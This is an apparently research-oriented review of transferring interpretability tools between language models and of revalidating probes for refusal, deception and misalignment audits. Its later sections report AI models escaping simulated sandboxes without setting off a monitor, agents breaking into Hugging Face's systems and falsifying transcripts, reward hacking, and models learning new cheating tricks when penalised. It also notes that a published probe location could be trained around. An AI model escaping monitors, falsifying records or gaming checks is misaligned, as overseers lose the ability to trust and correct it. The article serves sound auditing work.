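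| Texts used to fit the map | Refusal | Correct answers, science exam | Correct answers, common misconceptions | Accuracy of the sentiment probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School math problems only | 2% | −66% | 15% | 57.5% |
| Ordinary questions | 54% | 16% | 77% | 81.7% |
| Ordinary questions and unlabeled texts like those the tool reads | 102% | 88% | 98% | 89.6% |

The receiving models' own sentiment probes averaged 89.5 percent. Random directions recovered at most 1 percent of the refusal effect, so the effect depended on the particular direction carried over. For refusal, 32 extra prompts were enough for the full improvement.

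The ordinary questions used to fit the map included 600 from the science exam, but the tool for that exam barely transferred. The tool works on activations from a question followed by a possible answer, and the map was fitted only on questions. Besides covering similar topics, the fitting texts therefore have to produce the kind of activation that the tool uses.

Ridge regression explains why. Suppose the reviews in the earlier example had all been neutral, with a sentiment of 0. The first number in A would never have varied, so the regression would have set its weight to zero, and the carried steering vector would have been (0, 0). In general, if A's activations vary by a total of v along one of their main directions, the regression keeps this share of that direction:

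share kept = v / (v + λ)

If v is nine times the penalty λ, the map keeps 90 percent. Armstrong and colleagues combine these shares into a coverage score for each tool, and the score tracked recovery across more than 16,000 runs.

### Rotations and failed transfers

A rotation is much more restricted than a general linear map, but it may be enough to align language models. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, Murphy and Brostow (2026) calculated, for each word, the vector that most increases a model's tendency to write it. They fitted a rotation between two models' vectors for 6,000 words, much as hyperalignment does for two brains, and tested it on 300 other words.

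Murphy and Brostow judged the rotated vectors by their side effects. Pushing a model toward "dog" should also make "puppy" more likely, but not "carburetor". Across 56 pairings of models from different families, the side effects of the rotated vectors had a correlation of 0.78 with those of the receiving model's own vectors at middle depth. The best linear map reached 0.85. Their headline figure, that rotation recovers 92 percent, is relative to this linear map, not to the receiving model's own vectors.

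Murphy and Brostow also rotated vectors between language models and image classifiers that had not been trained on text. The rotated vectors had 84 to 85 percent of the effect achieved with the best linear map, but only 20 to 23 percent of the effect of the receiving model's own vectors. The difference between these two percentages is much smaller when neither model works with images.

Other results show why random directions are an essential control. Armstrong and colleagues cite a study in which Syed (2026) carried a direction for misaligned behavior across four model families. The direction changed behavior, but random directions changed it about as much. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) reports a test in which Agarwal carried concept vectors between five models and counted how often steering had the intended effect. The rate for carried vectors was 71.0 percent, only 5.3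 points above the baseline of 65.7 percent. The rate for the models' own vectors was 68.0 percent, which was not significantly different from the rate for carried vectors.

Researchers can also fit a map between two models without running any text through them. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) does this by matching the vectors that the models use to score each possible output word. Maps fitted this way transferred steering vectors from the 1- and 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 models to the 8-billion-parameter one, where they had similar effects in most cases.

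### One dictionary for two models

A map carries a tool that already exists. Crosscoders help researchers find features that two models share, or that only one of them has. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that reads the activations of both models on the same text and describes them with a single list of features. Each feature has one strength but two directions, dA and dB:

A's activation ≈ sum of strength × dA over the active features

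B's activation ≈ sum of strength × dB over the active features

If a feature matters only in A, training should make dB very short. Researchers therefore sort features by their relative length:

A's share = ‖dA‖ / (‖dA‖ + ‖dB‖)

A feature with lengths 3 and 3 has a share of 0.5 and counts as shared. One with lengths 9 and 1 has a share of 0.9, so it belongs mostly to A.

Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, explain why this method overstates how much models have in common. A feature that helps to describe both models reduces the error for each, so training tends to produce shared features over features specific to one model. When they compared Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen3 8B, Llama's average share of even the 500 features most specific to it was only 0.89, so those features still contributed to the description of Qwen.

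*Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) found the same bias when comparing an ordinary model with a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its neurons for each token. Some features that the crosscoder classed as shared had exactly opposite directions in the two models. Directions in two unrelated coordinate systems would normally be close to perpendicular, so this may be an artifact of how the crosscoder was trained.

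Jiralerspong and Bricken's solution is to reserve some features for each model and fix their direction in the other model at zero. They tested this on artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, of which about 51 were exclusive to each model. The new version found more of the exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder, but it also produced more false positives. Some of these were shared concepts, which training can store twice, once in each model's reserved section.

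In real models, the reserved features included one for Chinese government narratives in Qwen and one for American exceptionalism in Llama. A separate comparison found a feature in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B for refusing to reproduce copyrighted text. Strengthening or weakening these features changed the models' answers as expected, which is good evidence that the features affect behavior.

The evidence that features from the reserved sections are exclusive to one model is weaker. Jiralerspong and Bricken used a linear map to transfer features from one model to the other, steered both models with them, and had an AI judge rate how similar the results were. Features from the reserved sections got the highest exclusivity score more often than other features did. But Armstrong and colleagues found that a map also fails when the feature rarely activates on the texts used to fit the map, so a rare feature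 could seem exclusive even if both models have it.

Crosscoders can also transfer tools between models. Jiralerspong and Bricken took a vector that makes Llama flatter its users, found the shared features most similar to it, and combined those features' directions in Qwen. The resulting vector made Qwen similarly flattering.

### Repeating the procedure

Neuroscientists have long had to find the same brain area in each new person. They define the brain's language network by function rather than anatomy, as AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) note in *The LLM Language Network*. In a localizer experiment, a volunteer in a scanner reads sentences and lists of made-up words, and the researchers select the voxels that respond more to the sentences.

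They do this person by person because the layout of association cortex varies so much between people. Suppose language is at point 10 and general problem-solving at point 12 in one person, and the positions are swapped in another. In an average of the two brains, both points would respond moderately to both kinds of task, so neither would seem specialized. An atlas of the language network based on more than 800 people is therefore probabilistic. Researchers can use it as a guide to where to look, much as they can use a layer number from another training run.

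AlKhamissi and colleagues applied this localizer to 18 language models. They gave each model 240 sentences and 240 strings of made-up words, and selected the 1 percent of units whose response to the sentences most clearly exceeded their response to the made-up words. A unit is one coordinate of the residual stream after one layer, so a Llama model with 8 billion parameters has 131,072 units.

All 18 models had such units. The researchers ablated them in ten models, and all ten lost much of their ability to handle language. Without them, Mistral 7B continued "The quick brown fox" by repeating "fool", but it still gave the usual ending when the same number of random units were ablated. Ablating even 0.125 percent of the units had a large effect.

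The random units may not be a fair comparison, though. If the localizer tends to select the few coordinates of the residual stream that take extreme values, removing them might disrupt a model regardless of what they represent. Ablation would then exaggerate how specialized the units are for language. Random units from the same layers with similar typical values would be a better control. The analogy with the brain is also incomplete. People with damage to their language areas can often still do arithmetic, but a model without its language units can't do any task it receives as text.

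The results for other abilities varied more. The researchers looked for demanding-reasoning units by comparing hard and easy arithmetic, and for social-reasoning units by comparing stories about people with false beliefs and stories about outdated photographs. Ablation had the expected effect in only three of ten models for reasoning and four of ten for social tasks. The other models may lack specialized units for these abilities, or the localizer may have missed them.

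In Xu's search for induction heads, his selection threshold carried over to larger models better than his participation-ratio ranking did. He selected heads that paid at least 50 times as much attention to the right token as they would if they spread their attention evenly. He had chosen this threshold on Pythia 410M, but in three larger models the selected heads still accounted for 94 to 100 percent of the effect of ablating induction heads. In Pythia 1B, the threshold selected three heads, while a lower one selected six. The ranking had picked out retrieval heads in the 51-million-parameter model but was less useful in the larger ones, where most of the top-ranked heads were in the first two layers and had no specific role in the task.

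### Why not search again every time?

For simple attention patterns, software that finds circuits automatically largely removes the need to carry anything over from one model to another. Testing every head on repeated random tokens takes little compute, so there is not much reason to rely on an old list of induction heads.

Other tools, such as the circuits that Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted from Pythia, take more work to rebuild. Chen and colleagues saved 30 to 50 percent of the computation needed to train a sparse autoencoder on Pythia 160M by starting from a translated version of one trained on Pythia 70M.

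Collecting labels for a probe can take more work than the computation. Labels that describe the texts, such as sentiment labels, still apply when the model changes, so anyone who still has the texts can run them through the new model and build a new probe. But Sadeghi and Becker also built a probe for questions that a model can't answer, and its labels required six answers from each model to each of 4,000 questions. When carried over to another model, this probe kept 89 to 96 percent of the advantage over chance that the receiving model's own probe had. It is still an imperfect substitute for a new probe, because the sets of questions that the models couldn't answer overlapped only moderately.

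Repeating the search in a new model also doesn't show whether that model has the mechanism. A localizer that selects the top 1 percent of units will return 1 percent of them even if none is specialized. AlKhamissi and colleagues could tell that the reasoning localizer had failed in most models only because they ablated the units it selected.

A tool carried over to a new model can also fail without anyone noticing. Armstrong and colleagues' coverage score can show that the texts used to fit the map were unsuitable, but it can't show that the new model lacks the concept or represents it in a way no linear map can capture, because it uses only the tool, the ridge penalty and the original model's activations.

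A small test on the new model is therefore necessary with either approach, and for a probe it can require only a few labeled texts. With 20 texts, half of them positive, a probe that is 90 percent accurate will classify at least 16 correctly about 96 percent of the time, while one that guesses at random will do so only 0.6 percent of the time.

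## What this means for auditing safety-relevant mechanisms

Some mechanisms in a language model matter for safety, such as those that make it refuse a dangerous request, deceive a user or recognize that someone is testing it. Suppose researchers have located one of these mechanisms in one model, and an auditor reuses that location or probe to check a second model. If it fails there and the auditor doesn't notice, the second model may pass an audit it should have failed.

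How much the auditor can reuse depends on how the two models are related.

| Model to be audited | What it shares with the old model | How the old location can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Later checkpoint of the same run | all training up to the earlier checkpoint | The mechanism may have formed or moved since then. |
| Another fine-tune of the same base model | the base model's weights | Fine-tuning may have added components elsewhere. |
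| Retrained model with a new seed | architecture and usually data | Head numbers and directions are arbitrary, and the layer may shift. |
| New architecture | perhaps some of the data | The layers may not correspond at all. |

### Why auditors want internal evidence

Auditors would have less need to look inside a model if its behavior and writing revealed enough. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models before release, explains that people typically oversee an AI agent by having another AI system review its actions and written reasoning. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make this possible are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

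The Chinese news article *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved math problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, without writing down any working. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. The article also reports that AISI told models to escape from simulated sandboxes (isolated test environments) while a monitor checked only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45 percent of the attempts by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models.

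The 45 percent figure excludes the 64 percent of test runs in which Mythos refused to try. It escaped unnoticed in about 16 percent of all runs (0.36 × 0.45). AISI tested a pre-release version without its safeguards, and the monitor caught nearly all of the escapes that needed the most complex actions. A probe could still add useful evidence, because it works on activations and doesn't require the model to write down its reasoning.

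Developers differ in how much they use internal evidence. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) calls monitorability a core pillar of the company's safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough). It mentions activations as a possible source of evidence, but OpenAI has so far also relied on written reasoning, which it expects to become harder to monitor. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on the safety report for OpenAI's Astra model, says that OpenAI uses no other white-box techniques (methods that examine a model's internals), although the company is investing in alternatives.

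Google seems to have gone further with probes, since *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) cites another 2026 paper called "Building production-ready probes for Gemini". *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, reports that an internal signal accompanies reward hacking and that probes detect it in real time.

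Outside investigators may not have access to the model. In July 2026, AI agents running a cybersecurity benchmark at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Henry (2026) points out in *Unread, Not Unreadable* that investigators from METR and Redwood Research worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts and could not query the main model involved. The investigators found that the agents had successfully falsified parts of roughly 7 percent of the evaluated transcripts. A probe would have been no use to the investigators unless OpenAI had recorded the model's activations during the incident.

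### The depth of refusal directions

The best data on where a safety mechanism is located come from *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), in which Arditi, Obeso and colleagues searched 13 chat models for the residual-stream direction that most strongly influences refusal. The table shows the nine models that share a layer count with at least one other. Layer numbers start at 0.

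| Number of layers | Layer of the refusal direction |
|---|---|
| 32 | Llama-3 8B: 12; Llama-2 7B: 14; Qwen 7B: 17; Yi 6B: 20 |
| 40 | Qwen 14B: 23; Llama-2 13B: 26 |
| 80 | Llama-2 70B: 21; Llama-3 70B: 25; Qwen 72B: 62 |

Across the 13 models, the relative depth of the chosen direction ranged from 0.26 to 0.78, with a median of 0.56. Nine directions were between 40 and 70 percent of the way through the network. That range is a useful starting point for a search, but an auditor who checked only those layers would have missed the chosen direction in four models.

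Relative depth did not reliably predict the location of the refusal direction, even within one model family. In Llama-2 13B, Arditi and colleagues chose a direction 65 percent of the way through the network. The same relative depth in Llama-2 70B is layer 52, but the direction they chose there was at layer 21.

The real differences may be smaller than these figures suggest. The researchers picked only the best candidate for each model, so if many layers were nearly as good, a tiny difference between them could have moved the choice to a distant layer. They also excluded the last fifth of every network by rule, to avoid directions that merely block particular output words, so the results provide no evidence about those layers.

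Later work has found more than one refusal direction, as the title of *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) indicates. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) separates two components in Gemma-2-9B, one with an effect detectable from layer 9 and another whose effect emerges at layer 20. An auditor who checked only layer 9 could find the first, conclude that refusal worked as expected, and miss the second.

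### When refusal forms during training

Whether a later checkpoint is the easiest of the four cases depends on what happened between the checkpoints. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) tracked representations of moral content and the refusal direction through the training of OLMo-3, whose developer releases many of its checkpoints.

The moral representation formed during pretraining. The first stage of fine-tuning rotated it by about 40 degrees, and later stages left it almost unchanged. But the refusal direction mostly formed after pretraining. Its cosine similarity with the closest equivalent in the base model was 0.155, which is higher than expected for unrelated directions but far below the 0.757 between the moral representations before and after fine-tuning.

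These cosines suggest how well an old probe would work. Suppose a model's activations on two kinds of request differ by 4 standard deviations along the best direction, the noise is the same in every direction, and the auditor resets the probe's threshold. The separation along the old probe's direction is then 4 standard deviations times the cosine.

| Cosine between old and new direction | Separation that remains | Accuracy of the old probe |
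|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 98% |
| 0.757 | 3.0 | 93% |
| 0.155 | 0.6 | 62% |

(The separation is invented.) The old probe for moral content would still be usable, but the old refusal probe would do only slightly better than guessing. An auditor therefore has to check whether the earlier checkpoint came before or after the training that produced the mechanism.

Reblitz-Richardson also compared OLMo-3 with a Llama, a Qwen and a GPT-OSS model. In all four, the decision to refuse was readable at the marker between the prompt and the answer, but the models seemed to base it on different information. OLMo-3 and GPT-OSS responded mainly to whether a request was harmful, while Llama drew on broader moral content, and the result for Qwen was unclear. These differences are tentative because only OLMo-3 had the full causal test. If they hold up, an auditor could not tell which requests will trigger refusal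 just by finding it in the expected place.

### Probes for deception

The layer where a deception probe works best may be weak evidence of where the mechanism is. *Rift* (2026) describes a probe trained to detect lies in a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, using honest and false answers about geography, science and history. At every layer, the probe ranked a random lie above a random honest answer at least 96.5 percent of the time. It transferred best between subjects at intermediate layers.

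A signal that a probe can read at every layer doesn't show where the lie originates, or even that the signal is about lying. According to the paper, the probe may have learned the format of the false answers. A model that deceives users in ordinary conversation might not produce the same signal.

*Telling FIBS* (2026) uses probes for sabotage and deception at six relative depths, from 0.3 to 0.9, rather than relying on a single location. Each depth is rounded to the nearest layer, so in a 32-layer model these would be layers 10, 13, 18, 21, 26 and 29. The probes are trained on the activations of a frozen language model. The depths and the training method therefore carry over to another model, but the probes have to be fitted again.

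### Misalignment in three fine-tunes

Fine-tuning a model on narrow harmful data, such as bad medical advice, can make it behave badly on unrelated topics, which is called emergent misalignment. In 2025, Anna Soligo and colleagues found that independently fine-tuned models had similar directions associated with this behavior. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, asked whether such models also use the same attention heads.

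Researchers used LoRA to fine-tune separate versions of a 36-layer Qwen model on three kinds of harmful advice. In each version, they ranked 368 attention heads by how far each one moved the base model's activations toward that version's misalignment direction. They then replaced the outputs of the top five heads with the base model's outputs for those heads and counted the misaligned answers.

| Harmful advice | Top five heads (layer.head, counting from 0) | Misaligned answers | After replacing the top five | After replacing random heads in the same layers |
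|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 21.4, 21.1, 20.8, 17.3, 18.3 | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 21.1, 21.4, 19.13, 18.3, 22.3 | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Extreme sports | 21.1, 21.4, 18.3, 18.0, 21.3 | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

Heads 21.1, 21.4 and 18.3 were in the top five every time. Their activity was also partly interchangeable. When Haseeb and Tahir moved it from one version to another, it restored 59 to 119 percent of the effect that the receiving version's own heads had on its preference for misaligned answers.

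This is good evidence that an address can carry over between fine-tunes of the same base model, even for harmful behavior that the base model didn't show to the same degree. But the other two heads in the top five were different in every version, so someone who audited the financial version with the medical list would have checked two heads that weren't on the financial list. The behavioral test used only nine prompts, and all three training setups specified the same seed, so the LoRA additions may have started from the same random numbers. Repeating the experiment with different LoRA seeds would show how much of the agreement comes from the base model.

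### The Assistant Axis

Unrelated models can learn a similar structure without having it in the same place. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families play up to 275 characters, such as a consultant, a bard and a ghost. They recorded the average activity for each character and found the main direction along which the characters differed. In all three models, characters similar to the usual AI assistant were at one end and fantastical ones were at the other.

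The researchers compared the models by how strongly each character lined up with this direction. The correlation was above 0.92 for every pair of models. Like comparisons of representational geometry between brains, this comparison doesn't require the models to share the same coordinates. The third most important direction was much less consistent, and Gemma's had almost nothing in common with those of the other two models.

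Lu and colleagues then limited how far a model's activity could move away from the assistant end, which reduced harmful answers to certain manipulative prompts by nearly 60 percent. The limit worked best in layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen and 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama. Both ranges are about 70 to 90 percent of the way through the network, but the researchers found them by testing many ranges in each model, and they also calculated the direction and the limits separately for each one.

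These studies all used existing models or fine-tuned versions of them. None retrained a model from scratch to test whether refusal, deception or misalignment would form in the same place again. Bali and colleagues did retrain models, but they studied attention heads in general, in models without safety training. Heads varied most in the middle layers, where many of the refusal directions are. The residual stream was steadier, so it may be a better basis for an audit tool than a list of heads, as long as the auditor refits the tool to each retrained model.

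### How many runs an auditor would need

Suppose that someone did retrain a model several times, and the mechanism was in the expected layers every time. If it fails to form there in a share p of all possible runs, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that would still produce such a clean record at least 5 percent of the time is:

95 percent upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

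| Runs without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Experiments with this many runs |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | GPT-2 small, in Bali and colleagues' study |
| 9 | 28% | each size of Pythia, in Trott's study |
| 50 | 6% | the smaller models in Bali and colleagues' study |

After five perfect results, the true failure rate could still be almost one in two. It takes 59 perfect results to bring the 95 percent upper confidence bound on that rate below 5 percent, and 299 to bring it below 1 percent.

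The formula's two conditions are easy to break. Researchers must choose the expected layers before they see the results, because afterward they can nearly always draw a range that fits. The runs must also be independent. Haseeb and Tahir's three fine-tunes came from one pretraining run, so they count as a single run for a question about retrained models, and the upper bound is 95 percent.

Developers are unlikely to pretrain a frontier model 59 times for an audit, but repeating only the post-training would take much less compute. If refusal forms mostly during post-training in other models, as it does in OLMo-3, repeating that stage would test an important part of the variation, though not the part that comes from the base model.

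### What a clean result at an old address is worth

An auditor who finds nothing at the old address has learned something only if the mechanism would probably have been there. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that the new model has the mechanism, and that the test never gives a false alarm. Let s be the chance that the test finds the mechanism if it exists. After a clean result, the chance that the model has it anyway is:

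remaining chance = (1 − s) / (2 − s)

| Where the auditor looks in a retrained model | s | Remaining chance |
|---|---|---|
| The old head number, in a layer with 12 heads | 8% | 48% |
| Layers that were right in all of 5 runs | 55% | 31% |
| Layers that were right in all of 9 runs | 72% | 22% |
| Layers that were right in all of 50 runs | 94% | 6% |

The last three rows use the worst failure rate that the bound allows. A clean result at the old head number lowers the chance only from 50 to 48 percent, so it has almost no value. Even these figures are optimistic, because they assume that the test always detects the mechanism when applied in the right place. A backup head, for example, could hide the effect of an ablation.

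A test can also have no power at the position where someone uses it. Reblitz-Richardson wanted to know how much of the refusal direction lies within the moral representation, and checked the method on directions known to represent moral content. At the position where the model decides whether to refuse, these directions scored between 0.40 and 0.47. Random directions with a similar spread reached 0.557, so the test could not have distinguished even a genuine moral direction from random ones. Without this check, a low score for the refusal direction would have looked like evidence that it was separate from the moral representation.

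### Whether audits should specify locations

A standard that specified which layers to examine would greatly reduce storage, since auditors could save the activations of, for example, six layers instead of all 80. It would also make results easier to compare between models and over time.

Developers could use gradient routing to train an ability into a reserved part of the network, and an auditor would then know where to look. Since the ability could still exist elsewhere, the auditor would also have to test the model with that part removed.

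However, the evidence on refusal shows that auditing at a fixed depth would miss the mechanism in some models. New architectures could even make a fixed depth meaningless. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking architecture on monitorability* (2026) calls for companies to report regularly on how far their architectures allow hidden reasoning, because some designs could make models much harder to monitor. One such design feeds internal vectors back into the model without turning them into text. The first step of a circuit could then be in layer 30 and the second in layer 5 of the next pass, so later steps would no longer have to be in later layers.

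Publishing a location would also let a developer keep adjusting its training until the official probe no longer detects deception. This might remove the deception, but it might also favor a model that represents deception where the probe can't detect it. Ward and colleagues saw a similar problem with behavior, when models they penalized for detectable cheating sometimes learned another trick.

A standard should therefore probably specify the behavior, the tests and the minimum detection rate, but not where in the network the mechanism must be. If the developer deliberately built the mechanism into a particular location, the standard can specify that location too, because checking it also tests whether the design worked.

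### How to revalidate a tool on a new model

An auditor can still use the old location to decide where to start. The following procedure treats it as a prediction to test.

1. **Find out how the models are related.** Ask the developer which weights they share and what training happened after they separated. If they share no weights, discard the old head numbers. Fit any probe or stored direction again, or translate it with a map between the models' activations.

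2. **Define the mechanism by what it does.** Before looking at the new model, write down which behavior the tool should detect, where the mechanism should be and what result would count as a failure. For deception, the test set should include honest and dishonest answers in the same format, so that a probe can't succeed by recognizing the format.

3. **Search beyond the expected layers.** *EmoRSS* (2026) fits a separate probe for refusal at every layer and selects the layer where it works best. An auditor can do the same, then check the choice on new examples. If the best layer is far from the predicted one, the old location was a poor guide, but the tool may still work.

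4. **Check that the mechanism affects behavior.** A probe can detect information that the model never uses. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) describes how its researchers withdrew a result that depended on a transferred probe. They take as their standard that one should select a direction by intervening on it, and say that their own probe did not yet meet this standard. The auditor should compare the effect with that of random components from the same layers, and allow for backups.

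5. **Plant the behavior and try to find it.** Fine-tune copies of the new model to show a harmless version of the behavior, and have someone who doesn't know which copies are which run the tool. If it finds the behavior in all of 20 independently made copies, the upper bound on its miss rate is 14 percent. Real cases may be harder. Jordan Taylor, an author of AISI's reports on oversight, writes that auditors can usually find hidden goals that someone has planted and that the model is aware of, but that current conditions may be unusually easy.

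6. **Measure false alarms on ordinary use.** *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of December 2025* summarizes a study of models that hide their abilities, in which sparse autoencoders found suspicious features but could not reliably avoid false positives. The old threshold may not suit the new model. A false-alarm rate of 1 percent sounds low, but it would mean 10,000 alarms in a million harmless conversations.

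7. **Report the detection rate with the result.** "No deception mechanism found" is much less informative than "no mechanism found by a test that detected 18 of 20 planted cases". If the tool failed the planted cases, the auditor should report that the test was invalid instead of reporting a clean result. Further training can change the mechanism, so the developer should repeat the planted cases and the false-alarm check before using the tool on a later checkpoint.
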